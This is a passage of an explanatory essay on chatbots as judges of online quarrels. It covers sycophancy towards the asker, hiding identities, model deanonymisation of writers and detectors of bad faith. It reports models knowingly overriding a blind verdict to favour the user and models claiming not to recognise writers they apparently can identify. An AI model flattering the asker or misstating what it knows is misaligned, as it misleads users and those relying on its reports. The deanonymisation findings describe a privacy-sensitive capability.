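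They conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because the models saw an unbiased verdict and overrode it. That conclusion may be too strong. GPT-4.1 also overrode the copy in 17% of the cases where the copy had ruled for the asker, and a judge who sincerely leans towards one side will find a contrary second opinion less convincing. In either case, users are better off keeping the blind copy's verdict than taking it back to the first chat for approval.

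Anyone using a model as a judge should also hide the identities, rather than leave that to the model. When Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for consulting a fresh copy of themselves, Qwen almost never used it for these disputes. GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20–70% of runs, depending on the instruction. When the models did use the tool, they often gave the copy too little information to judge the case.

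The same study tested how race and gender affected 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers compared each answer with the same model's answer when the prompt left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two, in logits.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
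| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version later in the same chat | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. In the last row, the chat contained both the original case and a version without race or gender, with an instruction to consider only the second. This removed any detectable preference for a group, but the answers were still far from the blind ones. So removing the names from a thread isn't enough if you paste it back into the same chat. Giving the models the verdict of a separate blind copy brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any of these prompts did.

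Both models are now out of date. A current model might follow such instructions better and may also have less favouritism to remove. But there is little reason to rely on an instruction when starting a new chat and replacing the participants' names with two letters hides who is speaking.

### Hiding the judges from each other

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether it helps to hide which model wrote which verdict when models read each other's verdicts. The experiment used TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three model judges, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, score each statement from −2 to 2 on its factual argument, its respect for others and its emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each judge reads the other two judges' scores and reasons and can revise its own scores.

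Before the three judges score anything, they all receive notes from a fact-checking model, labeled with its name. In the second round, each judge also sees the other judges' scores and names. Dietrich ran the system with all names visible, with only the second-round names hidden, and with all names hidden.

To measure deference, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be a judge's first and second scores, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average of the other two judges' first scores:

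$$\text{signal} = (s_2 - s_1) \times \text{sign}(\bar{s} - s_1)$$

The sign is +1 if the others scored higher on average and −1 if they scored lower, so the signal is positive when the judge moves in their direction. For example, GPT-5.2 first gave a claim about the minimum wage 0 for factual argument, while the others gave it −1 and 0, an average of −0.5. GPT-5.2 then lowered its score to −1, so the signal was (−1) × (−1) = +1. But −1 is as far from −0.5 as 0 is, so the measure can record deference when a judge ends up no closer to the others' average.

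A judge may also change its verdict because the others gave good reasons. Dietrich therefore compared the average signal with and without names, using 30 statements and five runs of each.

| Panel | Names visible | All names hidden | Effect of names | Effect of second-round names alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 | −0.009 |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 | −0.018 |
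| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 | +0.003 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 | +0.003 |

Hiding only the second-round names made almost no difference. When all the names were hidden, deference was lower in the panels of identical models and higher in the mixed panel. Dietrich concludes that the two sources of names have opposite effects, which cancel out in a partial test, and that names help different models coordinate.

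The results are too noisy to support this. The standard deviations ranged from about 0.18 to 0.32, and none of the effects was statistically significant. Dietrich ran the version with visible names twice under the same settings, once for each comparison. The Gemini panel averaged 0.407 the first time and 0.469 the second, and the mixed panel averaged 0.354 and then 0.391. Both changes are larger than the effect of hiding all the names from the same panel. The increase in deference in the mixed panel could easily be chance.

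The judges' scores in the experiment moved much closer together even without names. Some of this is probably random variation, since a judge whose first score was unusually high will tend to score lower the second time anyway. The rest probably comes from reading the others' scores and reasons. For someone who wants three independent opinions, preventing the judges from reading each other's verdicts therefore matters more than hiding their names.

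Current models might also work out who is speaking without the names. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Recognising a writer without a name

The same study tested whether models can name a person from one piece of writing, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models tested, gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. It was right for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that part of Reddit over the past year, 13% of comments by people who had posted 1 to 50 times, and 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. It also identified 55% of the reviewers who wrote some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference.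 Nobody had published those reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

How often a model recognizes an author also depends on the subject. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments on a C++ programming forum, but only 13% on a forum where people ask anthropologists questions. Longer texts were generally easier to attribute, and a debate usually contains several posts by each person. Hiding names therefore protects two occasional posters in a local quarrel fairly well, but not two regulars debating on a technical forum.

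A model with web access can identify a writer from facts as well as style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of its guesses were right. These users were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. But a model judge with web access may not need to infer identity from such clues, because searching for one sentence from a public thread could bring up the original page.

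The judge's own account of what it knows is unreliable. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words from an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7. It named her, but the reasons it gave for this and other correct guesses were often nonsense. It couldn't identify a friend of hers who had published little, though it guessed other people from the same circle. *Claude knows who you are*, by a self-described minor internet personality, reports a similar result, but one reader who tried it thought the successes came more from the topic than the style.

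When the next version came out, the same author reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that Claude Opus 4.8 refused more often and never guessed correctly. Some readers suspected that the model could still identify writers, since its reasoning sometimes came close to the right person before it said it didn't know. This is more plausible given what Desai and colleagues found with later models. They also found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface. A judge that says it can't tell who wrote a post may therefore still recognise the writer.

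None of these tests involved a verdict, so they don't show that recognition changes one, but a single case suggests how it might. LessWrong developer jimrandomh gave Claude Opus 4.7 an automatic transcript of a YouTube debate and asked it to check the facts and comment. Claude first worked out from context that one speaker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, and that another was his pseudonymous opponent. Numbering the speakers would therefore not have been enough to hide their identities. Claude then ruled that Yudkowsky had won easily, mainly because his opponent lacked an argument, but it also mentioned that Yudkowsky had studied the subject for longer. The verdict may well be right, since the opponent began by forfeiting.

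A model can be biased by who wrote an argument even when the writer isn't named. *Truesight* explains that models learn to predict the next word, and that the writer's identity is one of the best clues to it. A model may therefore infer from a paragraph that the writer works in finance or learned English as a second language. If author labels can change a verdict, a correct guess about the author's background might do the same.

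### Clues left in a thread

People often reveal who they are in more obvious ways. A reply may begin with the other person's handle or quote a post that contains it, so changing the names above the posts isn't enough. Writers also mention their jobs, families and earlier work. In a set of published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

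Other clues identify only the person asking. Some sites show "edit" and "delete" links beside a user's own posts, and these can end up in the pasted text. The chatbot may also have stored the asker's name or earlier complaints about the same quarrel. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person had written, so they switched to the programming interface for nearly all their tests.

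A model's training data may include an old public thread, and possibly how readers voted or who later admitted to being wrong. Redacting the pasted copy can't remove that information from the model. The safest test of a model's judgment is a debate that took place after its training data ended.

Rewriting the posts partly hides their style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified 10.4% of the Reddit authors, down from 16.8%. Famous writers were harder to hide. After the rewrite, Opus 5.5 still named the author of 27 or 28 out of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a model explain which features of news articles pointed to the author, then used rewriting instructions that addressed those features.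 This also made the authors harder to identify.

But rewriting can change the verdict for other reasons. If one person writes clearly and the other doesn't, a rewrite may improve only the second person's posts. It may also remove the sarcasm or hostility that the quarrel was about. For most disputes, removing names and handles but keeping the original wording is better. Rewriting makes more sense when the model is likely to recognise one of the writers and the asker mainly wants to know whose reasons were better.

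### What a blind judge still gets wrong

Blinding the judge removes only the effect of knowing who the participants are. Writing skill, speaking order and the model's own opinion on the topic can still affect the verdict. In the Mill Road quarrel, hiding A's name would not give the judge any more information about crashes on other roads.

Hiding identities also can't make up for a missing side of the story. Christian and Mazor's method worked because both parties had given their accounts. In *ELEPHANT*, the model had only one party's account, and rewriting the posts in the third person made little difference. Third-person rewriting can still help when the asker has only stated an opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which opinions introduced with "I believe" led to more sycophancy than the same opinions attributed to someone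 else.

Changing to the third person can also make models less sympathetic to the person complaining. In *What Did They Mean?*, models often supported a student or employee who described a problem with a teacher or boss in the first person. When the same story was in the third person, the models more often reinterpreted the complaint or took the opposite view. One possible reason is that models explain away the behaviour of people with higher status when nobody in the chat is upset about it. The study is small, but if this explanation is right, hiding who is asking would bias models towards the teacher or boss instead of the asker.

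*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports that models weighted most features of the text more like people did when they acted as outside observers than when they played the reader. But they weighted the length of the reply less like people did, and all of them became inclined to predict that the argument had failed. The blind verdict is therefore useful for comparison but not necessarily correct.

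Blinding removes some relevant information, such as the expertise of someone reporting facts that nobody else can check. A remark can mean something different between a parent and a teenager than between colleagues. A person's past conduct may also be relevant to whether they are arguing honestly, which the next section discusses. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing certain facts can make a decision fairer.

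Whoever writes the prompt should decide which details about the participants the judge needs before removing any. If a verified credential matters, the prompt can state it without a name: "Person D is a traffic engineer with access to the county's records." In a family quarrel, the prompt should say how the people are related but not which of them is asking.

### Judging the Mill Road thread blind

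Suppose A and B both want to know who argued better about the speed limit. They can test how much the asker and the order affect the verdict as follows.

1. Ask the model in a separate chat how well it knows each username. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 at its usual setting named about 90% of the authors it rated as very familiar and none that it rated as unfamiliar.
2. Replace the names with letters such as D and Q throughout the thread, including inside replies and quotations. Remove profile details, vote counts and "edit" links.
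3. Number the posts, then put each person's posts together in one block. The numbers show which post answers which, so the blocks can swap places without making the replies meaningless.
4. Ask a question that treats both people alike, such as "Who made the better argument, D or Q, or was it too close to call?"
5. Run the prompt several times in each order, with a new chat each time and with memory, custom instructions and web search turned off. Swap the letters in half of the runs.
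6. To measure the effect of the asker, repeat the test with one added line saying that the asker is D, and again with one saying that the asker is Q.

When a quarrel is known only from one person's story, a prompt from Isley and colleagues can help with the second step. It instructs a model to rewrite the story in the third person, call the asker "Person A", keep every material fact and add none. But it ends with the question "Did Person A act wrongly?", which covers only the asker's conduct. For a dispute between two people, a neutral question about both is better. Isley and colleagues compare the first-person and third-person replies only on whether they assign blame in the same way. A sympathetic opening therefore doesn't count as a difference, and users comparing their own results should ignore it too.

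The table gives invented results for 20 runs of each version, none of which ended in a tie.

| Runs won by A, out of 20 | A's posts first | B's posts first |
|---|---|---|
| A is asking | 9 | 13 |
| B is asking | 2 | 4 |
| Blind | 5 | 7 |

A won 22 of 40 runs when A was asking and 6 of 40 when B was. The asker effect is the difference between these shares:

$$\frac{9 + 13}{40} - \frac{2 + 4}{40} = 55\% - 15\% = 40 \text{ points}$$

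For the order effect, compare the columns. A won 16 of 60 runs when A's posts came first and 24 of 60 when they came last:

$$\frac{13 + 4 + 7}{60} - \frac{9 + 2 + 5}{60} = 40\% - 27\% = 13 \text{ points}$$

The 95% margin of error is about 19 points for the asker effect and 16 for the order effect. The asker clearly mattered. The order may have given a small advantage to the side that came last, but the 13-point difference could also be chance.

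The asker effect here is only about 1.9 logits, a fifth of the average for GPT-4.1 in Christian and Mazor's disputes, but it is enough to change the likely winner. A and B could each ask the chatbot and truthfully report that it took their side. As Klem and Peters point out, a model that supports both opposing users has to make inconsistent judgments, so at least one of those verdicts must depend on who asked.

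The verdict should come from the blind runs. B won 28 of the 40 and was ahead in both orders, so B probably made the better argument in this judge's view, though not by a wide margin. If the winner had changed with the order, A and B should have treated the debate as too close to call.

A won 30% of the blind runs, which is consistent with the 35% average for the two askers (55% and 15%). If A had won 60% of the blind runs, something other than the asker must have changed. For example, the redaction might have removed a fact that counted against A, and A and B would need to check the two versions of the thread before trusting either result.

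Few people will run 120 prompts to settle a quarrel, but ten blind runs, five in each order, are enough to reveal a large order effect and show whether one side is well ahead. It is even quicker to ask once as A and once as B, in separate chats. If the same person wins both times, the verdict probably doesn't depend on who is asking. If the verdict favors whoever is asking, or goes against them, neither answer is worth showing to the other person, and a blind test is the next step.

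## Can a model tell who is arguing in bad faith?

A model can often recognise conduct that people associate with bad faith, such as insults and sudden changes of subject. It has much less evidence of whether someone has a hidden aim, because transcripts rarely reveal aims directly. Researchers have mostly compared models' answers with the impressions of other readers, who didn't know the writers' aims either.

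### Same words, different aims

*Assume Bad Faith* (Davis, 2023), a LessWrong essay, starts from Wikipedia's definition of bad faith as a sustained deception in which someone professes one set of feelings and acts on another. A soldier who waves a white flag and then fires is acting in bad faith, and so is a company negotiator who has no intention of compromising. A soldier in uniform who opens fire is not, because the enemy can see that he is there to fight.

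Rudeness is therefore not bad faith, since someone who calls an opponent an idiot is usually being open about their feelings. Someone who repeats a false statistic they believe to be true is making a mistake. People also often commit fallacies sincerely, even though fallacies can sway a judge. Stubbornness is harder to distinguish from bad faith, because someone who ignores every counterargument may be hiding an aim, but may also be proud or have good reasons they can't put into words.

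Someone arguing in bad faith can also be polite, relevant and correct. In the Mill Road thread, B asked reasonable questions and was right about the speed limit, and only the private message showed that B was stalling. Suppose that C, an honest statistician, had posted the same words. Even a more capable model that reads only the thread would get the same input in both cases, so it couldn't accuse B without also accusing C.

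### Is the accusation any use?

Davis doubts that "bad faith" is a useful term, because hidden motives are everywhere. People evolved to hold beliefs that benefit them, and they argue most persuasively for things they have talked themselves into. Davis also thinks honest disagreements about facts tend to end quickly. If one friend remembers a concert being on Thursday and another has just seen Friday on the website, the first changes their mind at once. If two equally good students get different answers to a physics problem, each should immediately become less confident. Most disagreements that people care about last much longer, so Davis infers that they usually involve some motive other than wanting the right answer.

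In one example, a factory owner wants to build on neighbouring wetlands and an environmental group wants to stop it. The commission deciding the case has a mandate to protect birds but not wetlands, so the two sides argue about whether a gas from the factory harms birds, though neither cares much about the answer. A model asked which side is arguing in bad faith should answer that both are, but it could still judge which side is right about the gas.

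Davis also objects that an accusation of bad faith is too vague. The accuser doesn't say what the hidden motive is, so the accused person can only insist on their good faith, which amounts to an implausible claim to have no agenda. Davis recommends replying to what people write and treating their motives as off topic. If someone evades every question, the last resort is to suggest a specific motive, such as not wanting to admit a contradiction. The other person can then explain what else they had in mind.

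One reviewer of the essay on LessWrong argued that many lasting disagreements come from different starting beliefs. Someone who has watched five traffic schemes fail can honestly need more evidence about Mill Road than someone who has watched five succeed. Another objected that people who accuse others of bad faith often mean something other than a hidden motive, so showing that hidden motives are common doesn't show that what they're complaining about is common. A third thought Davis had missed the purpose of assuming good faith, which is to keep distrust between the two sides from growing. People can assume good faith without believing anything false, by remembering that they may have misread the other person.

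Davis also argues that someone who just wants to know what to believe rarely needs to distinguish bias from deliberate deception, since a false report is misleading either way. But Davis concedes that a biased person will often give way to a good enough argument, while a liar keeps lying until caught. For A, this difference matters most, because another hour of looking for crash figures might change B's mind if B is merely biased, but would give B the delay B wants if B is stalling.

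How common bad faith is depends on how it is defined. If any unstated motive counts, a model could accuse everyone and nearly always be right, but nobody would learn anything from the accusations. An accusation is informative only if it is about something most participants aren't doing, such as deliberately hiding an aim that would change how the others respond.

### Two-thirds of replies on X

*In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could label replies on X as good or bad faith. The researchers collected 2024 posts from large American news organisations, Reuters and US government accounts, keeping only those with at least 100 comments. Two people independently labelled a random sample of the replies, and a third settled their disagreements. ChatGPT-4, now long out of date, then answered yes or no to whether each reply was in good faith.

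Under the criteria, signs of bad faith included:

- ignoring data
- broad generalisations
- changing the subject
- simple solutions to complex problems
- a sarcastic or aggressive tone
- personal attacks
- misinformation
- speculative accusations

Signs of good faith included relevance, reasoned disagreement, a respectful or playful tone, and concern for accuracy. The model received the criteria, the original post and one reply, but not the identity of the reply's author or that person's other posts.

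| | People: good faith | People: bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Model: good faith | 103 | 19 |
| Model: bad faith | 23 | 252 |

The model agreed with the final labels on 89% of replies, with a kappa of 0.75. The first two coders agreed with each other on 87.7%, with a kappa of 0.64. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs at the level of a human coder, but they compare the model with the final labels and the coders with each other. Since the third coder had to side with one of the first two when they disagreed, those two must have matched the final label about 94% of the time on average. That figure is inflated because their own votes helped decide the label, so the model was probably nearly as consistent as they were.

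The model missed 7% of the replies that people had labelled bad faith and wrongly flagged 18% of those they had labelled good faith.

By the human labels, 68.3% of the replies were in bad faith. The share was higher for replies to news organisations, at 79%, than for replies to government accounts, at 60%. When the model labelled all 31,283 distinct replies, it put 81.3% of those from verified accounts in the bad-faith category, compared with 71.5% of the rest. (The paper's abstract gives 91.7% for verified accounts, which doesn't match its results.)

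We can learn little about intent from these figures. One of the paper's examples of bad faith is a reply to NASA that mocks two astronauts for being old. It's unkind, but the writer isn't hiding anything. Another replies to a banker's warning about global risks by listing illegal immigration, rigged elections and violent criminals released without bail. It changes the subject and gives no evidence for these claims, but its writer may believe all of them. One example of good faith agrees with journalists who objected to NBC's hiring of the Republican official Ronna McDaniel, and adds that she belongs in jail. This reply is angry too, but it may have looked more honest because it agreed with the original post.

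The 68.3% is therefore better read as the share of replies that were hostile, off topic or badly argued. It also comes from heavily discussed posts by large institutions, and many people who reply to an institution like CNN don't expect it to answer. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the figure to X as a whole.

The same criteria might well pick out the wrong person in the Mill Road thread. B stayed on topic, asked for evidence and, at least on the surface, cared about accuracy. A generalised from a single crossing and kept to the claim after admitting to having no figures, which looks a lot like ignoring data.

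### Sudden changes of subject

A change of subject is at least visible in the text. Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts (2026), in *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation*, built a system to detect replies that derail a discussion by changing the topic. A language model reads a comment and writes several plausible replies. The system then compares these with the real reply, and a large difference suggests derailment.

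In an example from News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026), someone commented that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, must wonder how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through. The model's expected replies included "One too many?", but the reply instead called Zelensky a little tyrant who bans his opposition. The system doesn't need to determine whether that claim is true, because it measures only how far the reply departs from the comment before it.

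To test such a system, researchers need comments that people have already rated. *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a collection of 1,684 pairs of YouTube comments. Annotators rated each reply from 1 (fully on topic) to 5 (fully derailed) and marked which of 25 strategies it used. According to News Arena, 65% of derailing comments contained a leap in logic, 36% a red herring (an unrelated issue that distracts from the topic) and 20% a personal attack.

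The system correctly identified derailing comments about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as programs that measure the emotional tone of the words. Krykoniuk and colleagues report that it approached the level of agreement between human annotators. But it relied on different cues than the annotators did, which introduced some bias. Such a system can agree with people on one set of comments and fail on another where its cues no longer work. News Arena doesn't separately report how many ordinary comments the system flagged, which anyone would need to know before accusing a particular person.

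Even a perfect derailment detector would flag many honest people. In one pair of comments, someone with a detached retina hopes to have it fixed one day, and the reply urges people to vote for leaders who will reform the broken medical system. The annotators marked the reply as both a leap in logic and a red herring. A paid campaigner could have written it, or someone who can't afford their own operation. The annotators rated only how well the two comments fitted together, so their labels don't show which kind of person wrote the reply. News Arena's article therefore presents the system as an early warning for moderators, who would make the final decision.

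The method could also penalise originality. A reply that raises a point nobody had thought of will differ from the replies a model predicts, but it may be the most useful one in the thread.

A model would probably miss B's stalling. It would expect a request for figures from earlier years after A's claim about crashes on Mill Road. Each of B's posts was a reasonable response to the one before, and the stalling shows only in the sequence, if at all. A's story about walking to school departs further from B's question than anything B wrote.

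### Destructive comments and humble ones

Other researchers ask whether a comment helps or damages the discussion, rather than whether it is honest. In *Old but Gold* (Bassi, Marino and colleagues, 2025), annotators sorted 2,387 YouTube comments about immigration into constructive agreement, constructive disagreement, destructive agreement, destructive disagreement and neutral. Destructive disagreement was the largest group, at 45%. The annotators found the task hard, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.37).

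Older, simpler programs did better at this than prompted language models. On individual comments, the best of these programs was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It had a macro-F1 score of 60.6 out of 100. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 55.1, and the other three scored below 47. On whole conversations, the best simple program scored 75.3 and the best language model, o3-mini, scored 64.7.

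The winners relied heavily on labels from language models, though. GPT-4o had labelled each comment's position on immigration, and GPT-4o-mini had checked each comment for 13 divisive techniques, such as name-calling and slogans. With only basic features such as word counts, punctuation and emotional tone, XGBoost scored 31.9. The simple programs had also been trained on comments that the annotators had already labelled, while the language models had only instructions. That training let the programs learn the annotators' habits, which is a considerable advantage when annotators disagree this much.

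*SPOT* (2025) reports a similar result for critical interventions in French Facebook conversations. Smaller models trained on labelled examples beat prompted language models by more than 10 points, and adding context raised the best F1 score from 0.75 to 0.78. A forum that wants to detect a particular kind of conduct may therefore do better to train a small model on a few thousand labelled examples from its own threads than to prompt a chatbot with a definition.

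The language models in Bassi and colleagues' study were fairly good at recognising a destructive tone. They had more trouble telling whether a comment agreed with the one above it, which a model must get right to judge either person's intent. In one exchange, a comment told people to learn world history, and the reply demanded in capital letters that the United States close its military bases in more than 80 countries. The annotators thought both comments made the same anti-colonial point, but o3-mini labelled the reply destructive disagreement, treating it as a shouted slogan that ignored the other person.

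The most useful input for XGBoost was whether a comment used any of the 13 techniques. This suggests asking a language model to find specific techniques before anyone judges the comment as a whole.

Intellectual humility, or acknowledging the limits of one's own knowledge, might seem a sign of good faith. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three people label 359 Reddit posts about American politics for signs of humility and of arrogance, such as exaggerated expertise. After the three had compared notes over several rounds and the rarest labels had been dropped, their average agreement (kappa) was 0.63. They then reviewed the posts again to agree on final labels.

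Given the definitions but no examples, GPT-4.1 sorted posts into humble, arrogant and neutral with an average F1 score of 0.74. It mistook about 40% of the humble posts and about 40% of the arrogant posts for neutral ones. These mistakes are relatively harmless, because labelling an arrogant person neutral does not treat them unfairly. The human annotators had seen the surrounding comments, and D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that later classifiers should use that context too.

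Humility differs from politeness, since a person can be angry and still admit what they don't know. It also differs from honesty. In a randomised experiment, D'Alonzo and colleagues found that prompting people while they wrote could make their posts humbler. If people can write more humbly when prompted, they can also do so to appear reasonable. B, for example, could have written a humble sentence such as "I may be wrong, but could you show me the injury figures?"

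### How many accusations would be right?

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people on a forum are arguing in bad faith, and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of the honest people. It flags 45 of the people arguing in bad faith and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 32% of the 140 people it flags are arguing in bad faith.

In general, let $b$ be the share of people in bad faith, $s$ the share of them that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of honest people that it flags by mistake. The chance that an accusation is correct is

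$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

The table applies this to the imaginary detector and to one with ChatGPT-4's error rates in Chen and colleagues' test, where $s$ was 93% and $f$ was 18%.

| Share in bad faith | Imaginary detector | ChatGPT-4's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 21% |
| 20% | 69% | 56% |
| 68.3% | 95% | 92% |

ChatGPT-4's accusations look reliable in the last row mainly because most replies in that sample met the definition of bad faith. On a forum where only one person in twenty argues in bad faith, about four in five of its accusations would be wrong. For nine in ten accusations to be correct there, a detector that caught 45 of the 50 bad-faith arguers among 1,000 people could flag only 5 of the 950 honest ones. None of the detectors described above has come close to that.

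A person who asks whether an opponent is arguing in bad faith has usually noticed something odd, so the share may be higher than 5% in the cases that reach a chatbot. But people in a quarrel are quick to suspect each other, and many will ask only because they are losing. The person asking is also one of the parties, and models tend to favour the asker. Nobody seems to have measured how often such suspicions are justified, so a user can't tell which row of the table applies.

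### What someone did in other threads

More evidence about the person could help a model detect bad faith. *On the concept of "good faith"*, moderation guidance on the Boing Boing forum, says that only a user's history can settle the question, so moderators have to look at what the person has done and whether their positions are consistent across topics. The guidance calls this probably the hardest and most time-consuming part of the job. It's especially difficult with new users, who have no history to examine.

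Some parts of a person's history are more useful than others for detecting bad faith. Suppose that 60% of people who are stalling, and 10% of honest people, respond to every answer by asking for something else. If 5% of participants are stalling, the odds that B is one of them start at 1 to 19 and rise to 6 to 19 after B does this, a probability of 24%. Learning that B did the same thing last month doesn't justify multiplying the odds by six again, which would give 65%. An honest pedant is pedantic everywhere, so finding the same behavior in ten threads mostly shows that B has a habit.

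Inconsistency is stronger evidence of bad faith. If B declared last month, from one year's figures, that a speed limit in the next town had obviously worked, then B's demands on Mill Road are hard to explain as a general respect for evidence. The same is true if B regularly drops a question as soon as someone answers it, or turns up only in the week before a consultation closes. None of this proves deception, since people sincerely demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike, but an honest pedant would be much less likely to have such a record.

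D'Alonzo and colleagues found that posts in humbler communities tended to be followed by humbler posts, and posts in more arrogant communities by more arrogant posts. A sneer that would stand out on a gardening forum may be normal elsewhere, so it makes sense to compare someone's conduct with that of others in the same forum before treating it as a sign of character.

Looking at past conduct conflicts with hiding who the participants are. To collect B's old posts, somebody needs to know B's username. A model that reads those posts will learn B's politics, job and friends, and may recognise B from the writing. If the same model then judges the speed limit argument, it could mark down a sound objection because B was unpleasant to someone last year.

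The solution is to answer the two questions separately. One model, or one chat, judges the argument from the thread with the names hidden. Another examines the histories, with each person keeping the same letter throughout. Whoever collects the posts should apply the same fixed rule to both sides, such as taking each person's last 20 threads. Otherwise, a participant who collects them can pick the opponent's worst posts and none of their own. A long history makes a frequent poster easier to recognise, so the second step will never be fully blind, but recognising someone at that stage can't change the verdict on the argument, which has already been given.

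### The cost of a false accusation

Someone falsely accused of arguing in bad faith has almost no way to answer, because nobody can produce evidence of having no hidden aim. They seem to be stalling if they keep arguing, or admitting the charge if they stop. A model's verdict makes this worse if the accuser can post a screenshot of it as the finding of a neutral party.

Accusing someone of bad faith also damages the discussion. Boing Boing warns in its guidance that it nearly always leads to personal attacks and off-topic arguments, or drives away others who might have commented. The site asks users to flag a suspected offender instead of arguing with them about it. Even a reminder to assume good faith can have this effect because, according to Wikipedia's essay *Assume the assumption of good faith*, the person giving it can seem to be assuming bad faith themselves.

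False accusations probably affect some people more than others. According to News Arena's article, older systems for finding disinformation looked for grammatical mistakes and odd word choices, because many campaigns employed people writing in a second language. Many honest people also write in a second language. A detector that treats a blunt tone or a missed convention as a warning sign could likewise flag newcomers to a forum more often than regulars who know how to insult people without breaking the rules.

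Accusing an opponent of bad faith also lets the accuser avoid answering the argument. One reviewer of Davis's essay argued for assuming good faith for this reason, saying it stops people from using the other side's supposed motives to excuse their own.

### Reporting acts instead of motives

A model can defensibly report what each person did, with quotations that anyone can check. If it reports that B changed the subject in post 6, readers can look at post 6 and disagree, and B can explain. This follows Davis's advice to be specific without requiring the model to guess at a motive.

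A report on the Mill Road thread might look like this, with invented quotations:

| Post | Act | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A leaves B's question about other roads unanswered | "No idea about other roads, but I walk my daughter across there every morning." |
| 4, 6, 8 | B asks for a different kind of figure each time | "And in earlier years?" "What about traffic counts?" "Injuries, not just crashes?" |
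| 9 | A keeps the claim without the figures | "I don't have any of that. I still think it works." |

The report covers both people, which matters because a model that receives a complaint about B may look only at B. The report is also less dramatic than a finding of bad faith, and C, the honest statistician, would have no reason to object to it.

Anyone can count how often B asked for new figures, but deciding whether someone misrepresented an opponent takes more judgment. For that, the model should quote the original statement next to the later version. It can't quote an omission, such as B never saying which figures would be enough. It can only list the posts it checked, and a reader has to look for the missing statement.

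The request can be plain: "For each person, list any direct questions they left unanswered, any statements they wrongly attributed to the other person, and any changes of subject. Quote the words and give the post number. If there are none, say so. Don't guess at motives." Users should then search the thread for each quotation, because models sometimes invent or misattribute quotations, and check that the model hasn't missed a later post in which the person did answer.

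The report may suggest that A ask B which figures would change B's mind. C could probably name some and would have a reason to stick to them. B could name some too, but would then have to accept the result, publicly ask for something else, or stop arguing. This works better than asking B whether they're arguing in good faith, because everyone says yes to that.

Sometimes there is direct evidence of someone's intent. If B's friend published the private message, a model could quote it and conclude that B meant to keep A busy until midnight. That conclusion would depend on whether the message was genuine, which a model can't establish from a screenshot, and hardly at all on how well the model judges character.

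A can decide what to do without knowing B's motives. After a third request for new figures, A can say that the thread is going nowhere, send the council a comment before midnight and stop replying. That would be a sensible response to B, and it wouldn't be unfair to C.
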